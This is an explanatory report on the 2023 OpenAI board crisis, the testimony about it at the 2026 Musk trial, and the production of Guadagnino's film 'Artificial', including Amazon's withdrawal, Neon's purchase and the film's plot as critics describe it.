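Eddy used the subject to suggest a motive. She had Sutskever confirm that Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, whom he associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation Toner once had ties to. She also raised Toner's paper of October 2023. Sutskever remembered it as praising Anthropic, thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI, and at one point supported removing her. This testimony shows that Toner had connections to people close to a competitor. It is poor evidence that those connections caused the firing, because Sutskever, who wrote the case against Altman, opposed the merger and had recently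 been willing to remove Toner.

Sutskever also confirmed a remark that had angered staff in 2023. When executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner answered that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. In December 2023, she told The Wall Street Journal that she had been resisting a lawyer's claim that the directors would break the law if they did not resign. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he thought she was definitely wrong that weekend.

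Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His criticism of Altman is more credible because it did not benefit him financially. The same interests call for some caution about his statements that helped OpenAI, including his view that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced.

### The Musk trial, spring 2026

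Musk claimed that OpenAI had abandoned the charitable purpose he had paid for. His lawyers used Altman's firing to attack Altman's credibility, though it was not one of Musk's claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had remarked before the trial that part of the case depended on whether jurors believed the witnesses, according to a Verge report that TechYes reposted.

The jury in Oakland, California, watched Murati's recorded testimony on 6 May 2026. She complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Asked whether she had thought him honest by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and said, "Not always." The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars* also quoted a memo she had written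 to Altman, complaining that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals produced "chaos and churn". Until then the public had known Murati's views mainly through Sutskever and the two books. Her testimony confirmed that she held them, and the memo supports her account that she had put some of her criticism to Altman directly.

McCauley's video testimony followed on 7 May. She sorted the board's worries into "buckets", which The Mendocino Voice (2026) listed as resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns from senior people in the company. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reported the phrase that made the headlines. McCauley and Toner had published the same words in The Economist two years earlier, attributing them to senior leaders at OpenAI, but at the trial the phrase was given under oath. Toner, also on video, spoke of "a pattern of behavior"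 with "no one single cause" (Fortune, 2026), which matches what an unnamed source close to the directors told Axios in the week of the firing.

Sutskever testified in person on 11 May. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's dishonesty for the board. His deposition gave a slightly different account, in which he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but collected the screenshots when a director asked for them. In a longer version of the Reuters report, carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE, he said he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". He also called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

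According to an unsigned account on Sarkari Forms, a former safety employee named Campbell told the jury she signed the employee letter because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She was one of hundreds of signatories, but her testimony is a reason not to count every signature as a vote of confidence in Altman.

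Altman testified on 12 May, and Musk's lawyer began with the allegations that Altman had lied. The Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* quotes him as replying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." His denial was general, and it could hardly have been more specific, since much of the evidence against him was also general.

The verdict on 18 May resolved none of this. The advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted that finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder (2026) noted from the verdict form that jurors answered only the questions about time limits and never reached the allegations. The cut-off dates for the three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to The American Bazaar, so the question the jury answered concerned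 a period before the firing. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling set "a precedent to loot charities", according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI has dismissed the suit as sour grapes from a competitor.

### Settled, contested and unknown

**Who began the effort?** Sutskever wrote the case against Altman and had wanted him gone for at least a year. He also brought it to the outside directors, who then asked him for evidence, so they were taking an active part by November. Murati's role is contested. She told staff in March 2024 that she had never gone to the board about Altman and had only answered when directors came to her. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had long discussed removing Altman. This makes her sound more involved but does not contradict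 her, because she could have talked to Sutskever and given him screenshots without approaching the board. It is unknown whether she understood what he would do with the screenshots. He thought he had probably shown her the finished memo but did not definitely remember doing so.

**Was the ground honesty or safety?** The directors fired Altman because they did not trust him. Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and WilmerHale agree on little else, so this can count as settled. Whether Altman deserved the distrust is contested, and no court or published inquiry has ruled on it. Safety is part of the dispute because of particular statements he allegedly made about safety reviews. WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not the reason for the firing is compatible with this, since a director can object to a false answer about a safety check without believing that the product is dangerous. No document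 has appeared to support the story that a secret breakthrough caused the firing.

By WilmerHale's account and Sutskever's, the directors did not check the evidence thoroughly enough. Sutskever knew of no director who had spoken to the witnesses named in his 52-page memo, and nobody put the charges to Altman. Still, the three outside directors did not rely entirely on the memo. Murati said some of them had asked her about Altman directly. They also knew first-hand what he had told them about ChatGPT and the startup fund, and McCauley knew whether she had called for Toner's removal. It is still unknown how much weight they gave to their own experience and how much to the memo, because the memo and most of the directors' messages are not public.

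Sutskever has consistently said that he changed sides to save OpenAI. *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026) quotes him as feeling, after Microsoft offered to hire the staff and most of them threatened to quit, that "had I not done this, the company would be destroyed". He called the move a "Hail Mary", a last desperate throw in American football, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*. Other pressures may have counted too. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Brockman's wife, Anna, had wept and pleaded with Sutskever at the office. Sutskever denied under oath that he had worried about losing his equity, but his lawyer stopped him from putting a value on it, so outsiders can't judge how large that temptation was. He does not appear to have changed his mind about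 Altman. He wanted him back to keep OpenAI together, and two and a half years later he still told a jury that Altman had shown a consistent pattern of lying.

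## Writing, casting and shooting the film, 2025 to spring 2026

### Finding a studio

The trade site Deadline broke the news of *Artificial* on 3 June 2025, about a year and a half after Altman's firing. Its sources said Guadagnino was in talks to direct the film for Amazon MGM. They described a script about Altman's firing and return, according to The A.V. Club's *Luca Guadagnino reportedly sets real Artificial movie about OpenAI*. Guadagnino was available because *Sgt. Rock*, a comic-book film he had been preparing, had fallen through. TheWrap's *Luca Guadagnino Logs Onto AI Comedy ‘Artificial’ at Amazon MGM* listed the producers as Rich, Jennifer Fox, and David Heyman and Jeffrey Clifford of Heyday Films, which made the Harry Potter series. Guadagnino later became a producer too.

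Garfield, Barbaro and Borisov were in early talks to star. Garfield had just worked with Guadagnino on *After the Hunt*, another Amazon MGM film. Six days after the first report, Morris (2025) wrote in *Amazon’s MGM is reportedly making a film about Sam Altman* that nobody had signed a deal and Amazon had not formally approved the film, though it was hurrying the project and hoped to shoot that summer.

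Matt Belloni, who covers Hollywood for the newsletter company Puck, reported in July that the script had circulated in the industry for months, that Warner Bros. and Paramount had turned it down, and that some executives had called it "dull". Ruimy (2025) relayed Belloni's report in *‘Artificial’*, published on the film website World of Reel, and credited Courtenay Valenti, a senior executive at Amazon MGM, with taking the project on. Ruimy guessed that Rich's background in offbeat comedy had put the other studios off.

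Ruimy also reported a budget of $40 million, and TheWrap gave the same figure a year later. *The Social Network* cost about as much in 2010, not adjusted for inflation.

### Simon Rich and the sources of the script

Rich became a writer for the television comedy *Saturday Night Live* in his early twenties. He later created *Man Seeking Woman*, a surreal series about dating, and wrote the Seth Rogen comedy *An American Pickle*. He has also published several collections of comic short stories. His father, Frank Rich, is a former columnist and theatre critic for The New York Times.

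Rich had already made a book with OpenAI's software. *I Am Code*, which he edited with his friends Brent Katz and Josh Morgenthau, came out in August 2023, three months before the firing. It collects poems generated by code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. The model had not gone through the later training that made ChatGPT polite and evasive about itself, and many of the poems are bleak or hostile towards people. They are weak evidence of what goes on inside the model, since the editors asked for poems about its experience and then chose the ones they liked. But they show that Rich was using OpenAI's models, and finding them frightening, before most people had heard of Altman.

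Rich told the audience at the New York premiere that he had worried about AI since a childhood friend warned him of its dangers, according to Cheshire (2026), in *NYFF 2026*. Cheshire does not name the friend, who may be the same friend who worked at OpenAI and introduced Rich and his co-editors to code-davinci-002.

The script appears to be original. Rich has the only writing credit, and the published credits mention no book or article, whereas *The Social Network* credited Ben Mezrich's *The Accidental Billionaires*. Belloni reported that the script took a long time to find a studio, so a draft probably existed before Hagey's and Hao's books appeared in May 2025. Rich could still have used Hagey's extract, which ran in March, or revised the script after reading both books. Copyright does not cover facts, so he would not have had to credit either author for them.

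The best evidence about the firing came from Sutskever's deposition, which he gave as filming was ending, and from the Musk trial, which took place during post-production. Unless Guadagnino shot more scenes afterwards, the film reflects what a writer could learn by the summer of 2025 from the press, the books, Toner's public statements and any private sources.

In a note at the top of the draft that Belloni read, Rich called the script "the most accurate portrayal of what has happened to our world and why", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *Screenplay for Luca Guadagnino's OpenAI movie reportedly features Elon Musk*. His claim is about what the events mean, so a script could meet it even with invented dialogue in every scene. The note was also meant to help sell the script, because the first readers of a draft are people who might pay for it. Cheshire thought Rich had clearly studied the subject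 in depth, but that is a critic's impression of the finished film and does not identify Rich's sources.

Little is publicly known about how lawyers checked the script. Distributors of films about living people normally want insurance against defamation and privacy claims. Insurers often ask for an annotated script, in which the writer gives a source for each scene and marks what is invented. If Rich prepared one for *Artificial*, readers could use it to answer most questions about his research, but such documents usually stay with the lawyers.

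The film-makers do not seem to have relied on Altman's help. Garfield did not contact Altman before playing him, according to *Andrew Garfield didn't contact Sam Altman ahead of portrayal in Artificial*.

### Casting and filming

The cast began rehearsing in Italy in mid-July 2025, before most of the actors had officially joined. The trade press announced Garfield and Cooper Koch on 14 July, Cooper Hoffman on 23 July and Jason Schwartzman on 24 July. The first reports had named Barbaro, but her deal came after theirs and Borisov's, according to TheWrap's *Monica Barbaro Officially Joins Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’ at Amazon MGM*. Ike Barinholtz also joined in July to play Musk.

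Filming started in San Francisco on Wednesday 30 July, eight weeks after the first report. The crew worked in public places, so most of the early information about the film came from residents. KTVU's *Andrew Garfield, other celebrities, seen filming movie in SF* reported sightings that day in Dolores Park, the Fillmore district and Russian Hill. SFist's *People Are Spotting That OpenAI Movie Being Shot* (2025) collected photographs of Borisov in Dolores Park with Schwartzman, who had long hair and a beard, and of Garfield on Lombard Street. One Reddit user thought Garfield had "nailed the Sam Altman walk". Altman later told a story about the crew filming near his home.

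More actors joined the cast after filming began. Billie Lourd, Zosia Mamet and Chris O'Dowd joined in the first half of August. On 19 August Deadline named five more: Will Angus (who plays Amodei), Thaddea Graham, Nicholas Hamilton, Angus Imrie and Will Price. Rylance was the last to join, on 4 September. He plays Hinton, whose meeting with the young Sutskever opens the film, so Guadagnino probably shot the opening late in the schedule.

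By then the production was moving to Turin. Koch said in an interview published in mid-September that he was going there for the film, and *L'Unione Sarda* reported that the shoot was divided between Italy and California. Guadagnino had previously recreated Mexico City for *Queer*, largely in studios in Rome. *W Magazine* reported that the fashion designer Jonathan Anderson, who had made the costumes for *Challengers* and *Queer*, was involved again.

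Filming ended in October 2025, about ten weeks after it began. Albarn was working on the score by March 2026. Guadagnino had used Trent Reznor and Atticus Ross for *Challengers* and *Queer*, but they had also scored *The Social Network*, and hiring them for this film would have invited even more comparisons between the two. Amazon first planned to release *Artificial* in 2026, then moved it to early 2027.

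### Leaks from the script and the test screenings

Belloni, who had read a draft of the script, gave the first detailed description of the story in July 2025. In the draft, Altman is a liar and a schemer, and Sutskever is an idealist whom Altman and the rest of Silicon Valley use, push aside and finally betray. Musk has a minor part as a comic villain, more worried about his malfunctioning driverless Tesla than about AI destroying the world. The A.V. Club quotes one of Murati's lines from the draft: "Elon's not so bad, as far as dictators go."

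Belloni's account is the most reliable of the leaks because he signed it and had the draft himself, although Guadagnino had not yet filmed it. Belloni considered the draft a straightforward attack on the recklessness of the AI business. A year later he was still calling it an unflattering portrait, according to Esquire Singapore. Cheshire, who saw the finished film, did not consider it an indictment of the people behind AI. Guadagnino may have softened the script, or Belloni and Cheshire may have different ideas of what counts as an attack.

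The next leaks came from test screenings, where a studio shows an unfinished film to an invited audience and uses their reactions to improve it. Viewers usually have to promise not to discuss the film, so their accounts reach the public anonymously and second-hand.

*‘Artificial’ Screens …Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Social Network’ for AI* (Ruimy, 2026), published on 23 April, is the fullest account of a screening. The cut ran for just under two and a half hours, up to ten minutes longer than the finished film, and reactions were "mixed-to-positive". The first half centred on Sutskever, then the focus moved to Altman. Viewers disagreed about Garfield, whose performance became more exaggerated as the film went on, and some of Barinholtz's scenes as Musk were close to sketch comedy. Hoffman was popular, as was Schwartzman in a small part as a disgruntled technologist who gives Sutskever a speech about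 the risks of letting AI get out of control. Almost everyone liked the music.

Some of this may not have come from the screening. Ruimy's July 2025 article already described a naive and idealistic Sutskever, and a Musk who tries to merge OpenAI with Tesla, fails, withdraws his money and largely disappears. The April article repeats these points in similar words. Guadagnino may have kept to the draft, or Ruimy may have filled out a short tip with older material. The running time, Schwartzman's speech and the disagreement over Garfield were new, so they are better evidence of what the audience saw.

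On 4 May the gossip site Page Six Hollywood reported that the film's portrayal of Altman was "unsympathetic" and that its real hero was a lesser-known figure, a description that fits Sutskever. In June an anonymous insider told Variety that Altman and Musk were the characters audiences would "like the least", according to The Washington Times (2026). These sources may have overlapped, but they agree with one another and with Belloni's reading of the draft. The hostile portrait of Altman was therefore well established months before the premiere.

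Reports conflict on whether test audiences enjoyed the film. The Washington Times, citing the trade press, wrote that the Los Angeles screenings had been well received. Ruimy (2026), in *A24, Netflix, Warner Bros. and Focus Pass on Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’*, reported screenings in four cities and called them "a total letdown". But that article describes only the April screening, which Ruimy had earlier called mixed-to-positive. Ruimy published the harsher verdict two days after news broke that Amazon was giving up the film, and used it to explain Amazon's decision. TheWrap's *Amazon MGM Drops Luca Guadagnino’s Nearly Completed Sam Altman Movie* says only that some test screenings had reportedly taken place and that the film was still in post-production when Amazon dropped it on 19 June.

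### What Guadagnino thinks of AI

Guadagnino explained his own interest in the subject a week later, on the Italian television programme *Otto e mezzo*. He said AI itself was not the issue for him. According to a machine translation in TheWrap's *Luca Guadagnino Speaks Out on ‘Artificial’ Fallout*, he called it "just a technological gadget", unsophisticated and full of flaws, though likely to improve. He said current systems do little more than process data "scraped from everywhere", and use huge amounts of energy and water.

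He was concerned about the small group of people who control the technology. He called them an oligarchy with "truly radical control" and said they were changing the identity of the United States and of the whole world. He also spoke about the gap between rich and poor, which he had seen while filming in San Francisco. Homeless people, many of them addicted to fentanyl, lived on the streets while silent self-driving cars drove past. He called this "the perfect image" of what the film is about.

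This worry differs from Rich's. Someone who thinks AI is a flawed gadget has little reason to fear that it will escape human control, the danger in Schwartzman's speech and, according to Belloni, in the whole draft. One film can include both concerns, because a few people with unchecked power over a dangerous technology would alarm both men. But Ruimy's April report described AI as mostly in the background, behind the egos and ambitions of the people building it. That focus is closer to Guadagnino's interests than to Rich's.

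The mixture also affected the tone. The Playlist's *Monica Barbaro Says Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’ Is Both A “Madcap Comedy” & “A Horror Story”* quotes Barbaro's answer when asked which kind of film it is: "It's all of it." She also talked about how hard it is to portray living people.

Guadagnino was less accurate about the science. He said the scientists who had developed artificial general intelligence (AGI) believed it might one day become sentient, but in June 2026 OpenAI was still presenting AGI as a goal. AGI would not have to be sentient, and many researchers who expect it soon have no firm view on whether it would be conscious.

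## Why Amazon dropped the film and how Neon came to release it

### From partnership to withdrawal

Guadagnino was still finishing *Artificial* when Amazon, which was paying for it, became one of OpenAI's largest investors. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 February that Amazon would invest $50 billion, starting with $15 billion, with another $35 billion in the following months "when certain conditions are met". Amazon's investment was the largest in a $110 billion funding round. The chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank put in $30 billion each, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026).

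OpenAI, in turn, expanded its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud-computing business by $100 billion over eight years. It agreed to use about two gigawatts of computing capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. The two companies also planned customised models for products that Amazon's customers use, according to Amazon's announcement. Amazon was therefore OpenAI's investor, supplier and customer while its film studio was preparing a hostile portrait of OpenAI's chief executive.

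The postponement to early 2027 came in the spring and looked routine. It allowed for a premiere at the South by Southwest festival in Texas. The Playlist had reported that the aim was to avoid *The Social Reckoning*, a film about Facebook due out in the autumn.

A few weeks later Amazon dropped the film. Other distributors saw it at secret screenings on Wednesday 17 and Thursday 18 June, so Amazon had probably made its decision before Puck broke the news late on Thursday. Amazon confirmed the news on Friday 19 June. Mike Hopkins, the head of Prime Video and Amazon MGM Studios, reportedly made the decision and told Guadagnino, according to Screen Daily.

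In its statement, Amazon praised Guadagnino, said it hoped to work with him again and promised to help find another distributor. It said the film "will be better served if it were released by a different studio" but did not explain why.

Accounts disagree about how soon after the investment Amazon dropped the film. The News International reported in *Lucas Guadagnino breaks silence on Amazon axing his AI movie* (2026) that Amazon dropped it "just a few days after" it "inked" the deal. Cheng and Loving (2026), in *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic*, described the deal as "just closed". But OpenAI's announcement of the deal is dated 27 February, 16 weeks before 19 June. Some of the remaining $35 billion could have come due in June, but the companies had agreed and announced the deal in February.

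### Eleven days on the market

CAA Media Finance, which represents Guadagnino, handled the sale. By Sunday 21 June four possible buyers had turned the film down, according to a Variety report relayed in ComingSoon's *Netflix, A24 Pass on Andrew Garfield’s Sam Altman Movie After Amazon*.

| Company | Outcome | Relevant connection |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix | Declined | No known stake in OpenAI |
| Focus Features | Declined | No known stake in OpenAI |
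| Warner Bros. (its Clockwork label) | Declined | Had reportedly turned down the script before Amazon took it |
| A24 | Declined | Its backer Thrive Capital is a large investor in OpenAI |
| Mubi | Nearly agreed a deal, then lowered its bid | Had handled Guadagnino's *Queer* in several countries |
| Neon | Bought worldwide rights on 30 June | Had released *Anora*, which featured Borisov |

Buyers' opinions varied widely. One executive's deputies were so unimpressed that their company never considered a bid, while another person in the business called the film "excellent". A third had heard that the first hour was very slow and the second very strong. Ruimy (2026) relays these anonymous comments from Page Six Hollywood in *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’ Drew Mixed Reactions Following Secret Buyer Screenings*.

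Mubi, a streaming service and distributor that specialises in art films, was the early favourite. Ruimy heard that it nearly made a deal on Monday 22 June but backed away, and that it cut its offer after learning how many others had refused. If so, each refusal gave the remaining bidders a reason to offer less.

On the morning of 30 June, *Neon in Talks to Rescue Luca Guadagnino's Sam Altman Biopic 'Artificial'* (Loving, 2026) reported that Neon was close to buying the film. By that evening, Neon had bought it. *OpenAI film 'Artificial,' dropped by Amazon, finds a new home with Neon* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that Neon won the worldwide rights in a bidding process and would not disclose the price, so it is unknown how much of the film's $40 million budget Amazon recovered.

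### Did Amazon act to protect OpenAI?

Nobody has produced a document or a named witness to show that Amazon dropped the film for OpenAI's sake. The case is circumstantial, starting with the timing. Amazon had no investment in OpenAI in June 2025, when Morris described the studio hurrying the project along, but it had promised OpenAI $50 billion by the time Hopkins gave the film up.

The Nation (2026) argued that Amazon could have dropped the film for purely economic reasons, because even a blockbuster would earn far less than Amazon was investing in OpenAI. A one per cent fall in the value of a $50 billion stake would cost Amazon $500 million, more than 12 times the film's budget. But the size of the investment matters only if releasing the film would have put some of it at risk. OpenAI was unlikely to end the deal over a film, because it had signed long contracts and needed Amazon's computing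 power.

Embarrassment was a more realistic risk. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1 trillion. As a shareholder, Amazon would profit from a successful sale, and it had little reason to spend money publicising an unflattering film about Altman.

Guadagnino's reaction also suggests that something had changed abruptly. The New York Times reported that he was "shocked", because Amazon had supported the film until then. A week later he sounded less surprised, speaking on Italian television of "industrial policies that are certainly not new", as quoted by the news agency ANI (2026) in *Guadagnino's OpenAI Film 'Artificial' Dropped by Amazon*. He may have been shocked at first and then decided the explanation was familiar.

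He compared the case to the American network CBS's cancellation of a miniseries about Ronald Reagan in 2003. CBS said it was reacting to the finished programme, not to the conservatives who had attacked the script. *Artificial* faced no such public campaign, so any pressure on Amazon must have been private.

Suspicion has centred on Altman's relationship with Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chairman. The Hollywood Reporter described the two as friendly, according to Out. Altman attended Bezos's wedding, according to a Variety report reprinted in Hiru News' *Amazon MGM drops Luca Guadagnino’s Sam Altman film Artificial* (2026). Altman denies any part in the decision. "I never spoke to Jeff Bezos about it," he said, according to *Sam Altman Insists He Had Nothing to Do With Amazon’s Decision* (Welch, 2026).

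Even if Altman's denial is true, it does not clear Amazon. The Playlist, which attacked the withdrawal more fiercely than most, conceded that nothing proved pressure from Altman or OpenAI. It argued that "power need not bark orders when corporations already understand their own interests". That is plausible, since Hopkins would have known about his employer's biggest investment in AI without being told. It is also very hard to test, because a decision made this way would leave no instruction to find.

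#### The case for an ordinary studio decision

Amazon approved the film in 2025, before the investment, so the approval is only weak evidence in the company's favour. Its later behaviour is stronger evidence, because it kept the film for 16 weeks after the announcement and in that time held a test screening and chose a new release period. If the partnership alone had made the film unacceptable, Amazon could have dropped it in March. However, Hopkins reportedly decided only after watching a completed cut, and he may not have known until then how harsh the film was.

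The unofficial explanation is that the film had changed. According to Dark Horizons' *Amazon Dumps Guadagnino’s OpenAI Film*, Belloni cited a source familiar with Amazon's thinking in reporting that its tone "became significantly darker" than in Rich's script or Guadagnino's pitch. Directors do change a script's tone during shooting and editing, but Amazon can't have expected a flattering film. Variety reported that Amazon had seen all the early versions of the script, and the draft Belloni read in 2025 was already hostile to Altman.

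This explanation also conflicts with Amazon's denial, reported by TheWrap, that the film's subject or tone had anything to do with its decision. Either Belloni's source was wrong about the reason or the denial was at least partly false. Even if Amazon did object to the tone, it could still have been protecting Altman, since a darker film about him is likely to be less flattering.

Other anonymous sources thought the reason was simpler. Those who spoke to Page Six Hollywood said there was no "grand conspiracy", only a "question of taste", and that some people at the studio did not like the film. Amazon had reason to be nervous about Guadagnino's commercial appeal. *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’ Dropped by Amazon/MGM in Surprise Studio Exit* (Ruimy, 2026) pointed out that critics had derided *After the Hunt*, which Amazon released the previous autumn. Amazon had already spent most of the $40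 million, but a worldwide cinema release would also have needed a large marketing budget. Selling the film avoided that expense and brought some money back.

Doubts about the box office don't fully explain the decision. *The Social Network*, the obvious model, took more than $224 million, and The Next Web's *Amazon has dropped its nearly finished Sam Altman film* reported that *Artificial* had tested well, though accounts of the screenings conflict. Amazon also owns Prime Video, where a studio can release a disappointing film with little advertising. Contracts with the film-makers may have ruled that out, but the terms are not public.

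The other studios' refusals offer Amazon some support. Netflix, Focus and Warner Bros. also decided against the film, and they had no known stake in OpenAI that would give them Amazon's conflict of interest. A24 is a poor example because of Thrive's investment. But a studio has little to lose by turning down another company's film, whereas Amazon had developed this one and would have to explain giving it up. Netflix and Focus declined to comment, and they may have had their own reasons for avoiding a quarrel with OpenAI.

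Amazon let the producers sell *Artificial* within days to a buyer that would release it, even though the quarrel had been widely reported. It did not try to suppress the film, which it could have done by shelving it, as Warner Bros. did with the superhero film *Batgirl* in 2022. If Amazon was protecting anything, it was probably its relationship with OpenAI, which would suffer less if another company released the film.

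The conflict of interest probably influenced the decision, but the evidence does not show that it was decisive. Hopkins may have both disliked the film and known that releasing it would be awkward, and each reason would have strengthened the other. It is unknown whether he consulted Bezos or Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, whether anyone at OpenAI had complained, or whether the conditions on the $35 billion were still unmet in June. Internal messages from the weeks before 17 June would be the best evidence, but none have appeared.

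### Publicity, and why Neon could take the risk

Amazon's decision gave *Artificial* far more attention than a film without a release date normally gets. Two days after the withdrawal, mxdwn Movies' *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Becomes a Hollywood Story Of Its Own* (2026) suggested that the events behind the film were becoming as compelling as the film. News sites in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka covered the story, as did American political publications that seldom report on film distribution. On 5 October, the day of the world premiere, TheWrap was still running a story about whether Altman had been involved.

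The dispute also gave people a reason to see the film besides Guadagnino and Garfield, since they could now think of it as the film a technology company did not want to release. Nobody can yet measure the effect on ticket sales, and earlier cases had different results. Universal dropped the horror film *The Substance* before its premiere at Cannes in 2024, but after Mubi took it over, it earned $77.3 million worldwide and an Oscar nomination for best picture. *The Apprentice*, a drama about the young Donald Trump, also became notorious before its release in 2024, but most large studios avoided it and its audience was much smaller.

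Neon had fewer conflicting interests than Amazon because it is a film distributor with no cloud-computing business that sells to OpenAI. It also didn't have to finance the production, since Guadagnino had nearly finished the film at Amazon's expense. Neon's main risks were the purchase price and the cost of the release, and since it held worldwide rights, it could resell the rights for some countries to local distributors.

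The film also suited Neon, which had backed the last seven winners of the Palme d'Or, the top prize at Cannes, and had turned *Parasite* and *Anora* into Oscar winners. Neon is used to selling unusual films through festivals, reviews and prizes, so a film that divided buyers could still succeed if enough critics admired it. The quarrel with Amazon brought free publicity.

When it announced the purchase, Neon promised to release *Artificial* in 2026 and enter it for the Oscars. Amazon had planned to wait until 2027, so the film reached American cinemas earlier because Amazon dropped it.

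## The story the film tells

*Artificial* begins in Toronto in 2003 and ends with Altman's firing and return in November 2023, or soon afterwards. Together, the festival critics have described most of the story, though they disagree on a few dates and figures and don't reveal the last scene.

### Toronto and Google

In the opening scene, as Yorke (2026) describes it in *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times*, the 17-year-old Sutskever barges into Hinton's classroom and asks to assist with his AI research. Hinton sends him away, but Sutskever returns moments later and shows on the board what Hinton has overlooked. Adams (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Spills the Guts of Tech-Creep Sam Altman's OpenAI*, instead sets the meeting in Hinton's office, where Sutskever barely says hello before erasing the professor's calculations to make room for his own. Hinton, who constantly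 quotes poetry, is not much impressed.

Mann (2026), in a review for One Mann's Movies, dates this meeting to 2012, which is probably a mistake. Yorke and the New York festival's synopsis both give 2003, and Olga Artemyeva's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) in ScreenAnarchy places it in the early 2000s.

The next big event takes place in 2012. Hinton and Sutskever have built a working model and put it up for auction, and Google wins. Yorke gives the price as $20 million, while ScreenAnarchy gives it as $44 million. Both numbers could come from the same scene, since bidding passes through lower figures on its way up.

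At Google the two scientists hope to do independent research. An executive called John (Chris O'Dowd) stands in their way because he can't see how the company would make money from AI. Mann describes a meeting that John chairs in November 2014, at which Sutskever suggests that they might develop AGI within 30 or 40 years. Hinton, his teacher, calls this "dangerous nonsense" and says AGI is at least a century away. According to ScreenAnarchy, Sutskever's isolation at Google makes it easy for him to fall under Altman's spell.

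### From Brockman's apartment to the firing

Altman courts Sutskever with Musk's help. In The A.V. Club, Castillo points to a moment when Altman embraces Sutskever and the camera closes in on Altman's hand. By the end of 2015, Sutskever has left Hinton at Google and founded OpenAI with Altman, Musk and several others. In Yorke's account, Amodei leaves Google to join them a few months later.

OpenAI's first headquarters is Brockman's apartment, and its founders say they want to build safe AI and share it openly. They also party a lot. Mann singles out a slow-motion scene in which they celebrate a breakthrough with beer. Adams describes campfires, beer kegs, men waiting on Altman in his bunker, and Altman leading the entire company in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" Nobody seems to have a life outside work. When Murati joins, the men giggle and blush like schoolboys.

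Musk occasionally visits to check on progress. "I'm not good at waiting," he barks on one visit. Critics say less about his departure. In the leaked accounts, he leaves after failing to merge OpenAI with Tesla.

The company then races to produce a model that people can use, as alliances form and break. Reviewers say less about the launch of ChatGPT than about its makers' growing alarm. According to *Artificial LFF review* (Wales, 2026), the makers cannot control their AI, which is becoming smarter than humans and can spread misinformation and manipulate people. Sutskever and Murati turn against Altman because he puts profit ahead of safety.

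By the time of the firing, Altman faces accusations of lying, manipulating people and stirring up division to stay in charge. Sutskever has to stand up to Altman, who has been his loudest supporter. Sutskever is incapable of lying, even when OpenAI's future depends on it, and Castillo treats this as one of the main sources of tension. Altman stays remarkably sure of his own position throughout the crisis, according to Gohil (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificialʼ Is a Sharp, Darkly Comic Drama (LFF)*.

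Wales says that towards the end Sutskever has "real 'what have I done?' energy", which reminded her of *Oppenheimer*, the 2023 film about the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb. The comparison suggests that Sutskever regrets the technology, but he might equally regret the firing, as the real Sutskever said he did. Yorke calls the end "bitter" and says that by then few of these people appear to care about science.

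One sequence is hard to place in this order. The first teaser, which Neon released on 8 September, opens with Altman arriving at an isolated compound in an extremely expensive car while voices explain what he is up to, according to The A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield plots the fall of countries in the Artificial teaser*. Strange (2026), in *Amazon Buried the ChatGPT Movie Months After Its $50 Billion Deal*, describes him passing through a security gate and opening his laptop in a dimly sinister room with assault weapons all over the walls. Adams's mention of a bunker suggests that Guadagnino kept at least some of this in the finished film. But the teaser cuts straight from the laptop to a rapid montage of OpenAI's rise, so the scene could come from anywhere in the story.

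### How much time the five days get

Much of the publicity presented the film as the story of one week. *Luca Guadagnino’s OpenAI Movie Artificial Gets First Teaser Trailer* (Young, 2026) described it as "chronicling the tumultuous five-day period in 2023", and The Peoples Movies quoted a similar description. Outlets kept repeating this version while nobody outside the industry could check it against the film. It is also the easiest one-line explanation of why anybody would make a film about OpenAI.

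Neon's synopsis, which Karlston (2026) reprinted in *'Artificial' Trailer* on 18 November, mentions neither Altman's firing nor 2023. It starts with a breakthrough by Hinton and "a computer scientist", then moves to a race among Silicon Valley's best-known figures and a battle over who should control the technology. The unnamed computer scientist is evidently Sutskever, whom most critics consider the central character. Karlston sums up the story as a "two-decade artificial intelligence arms race".

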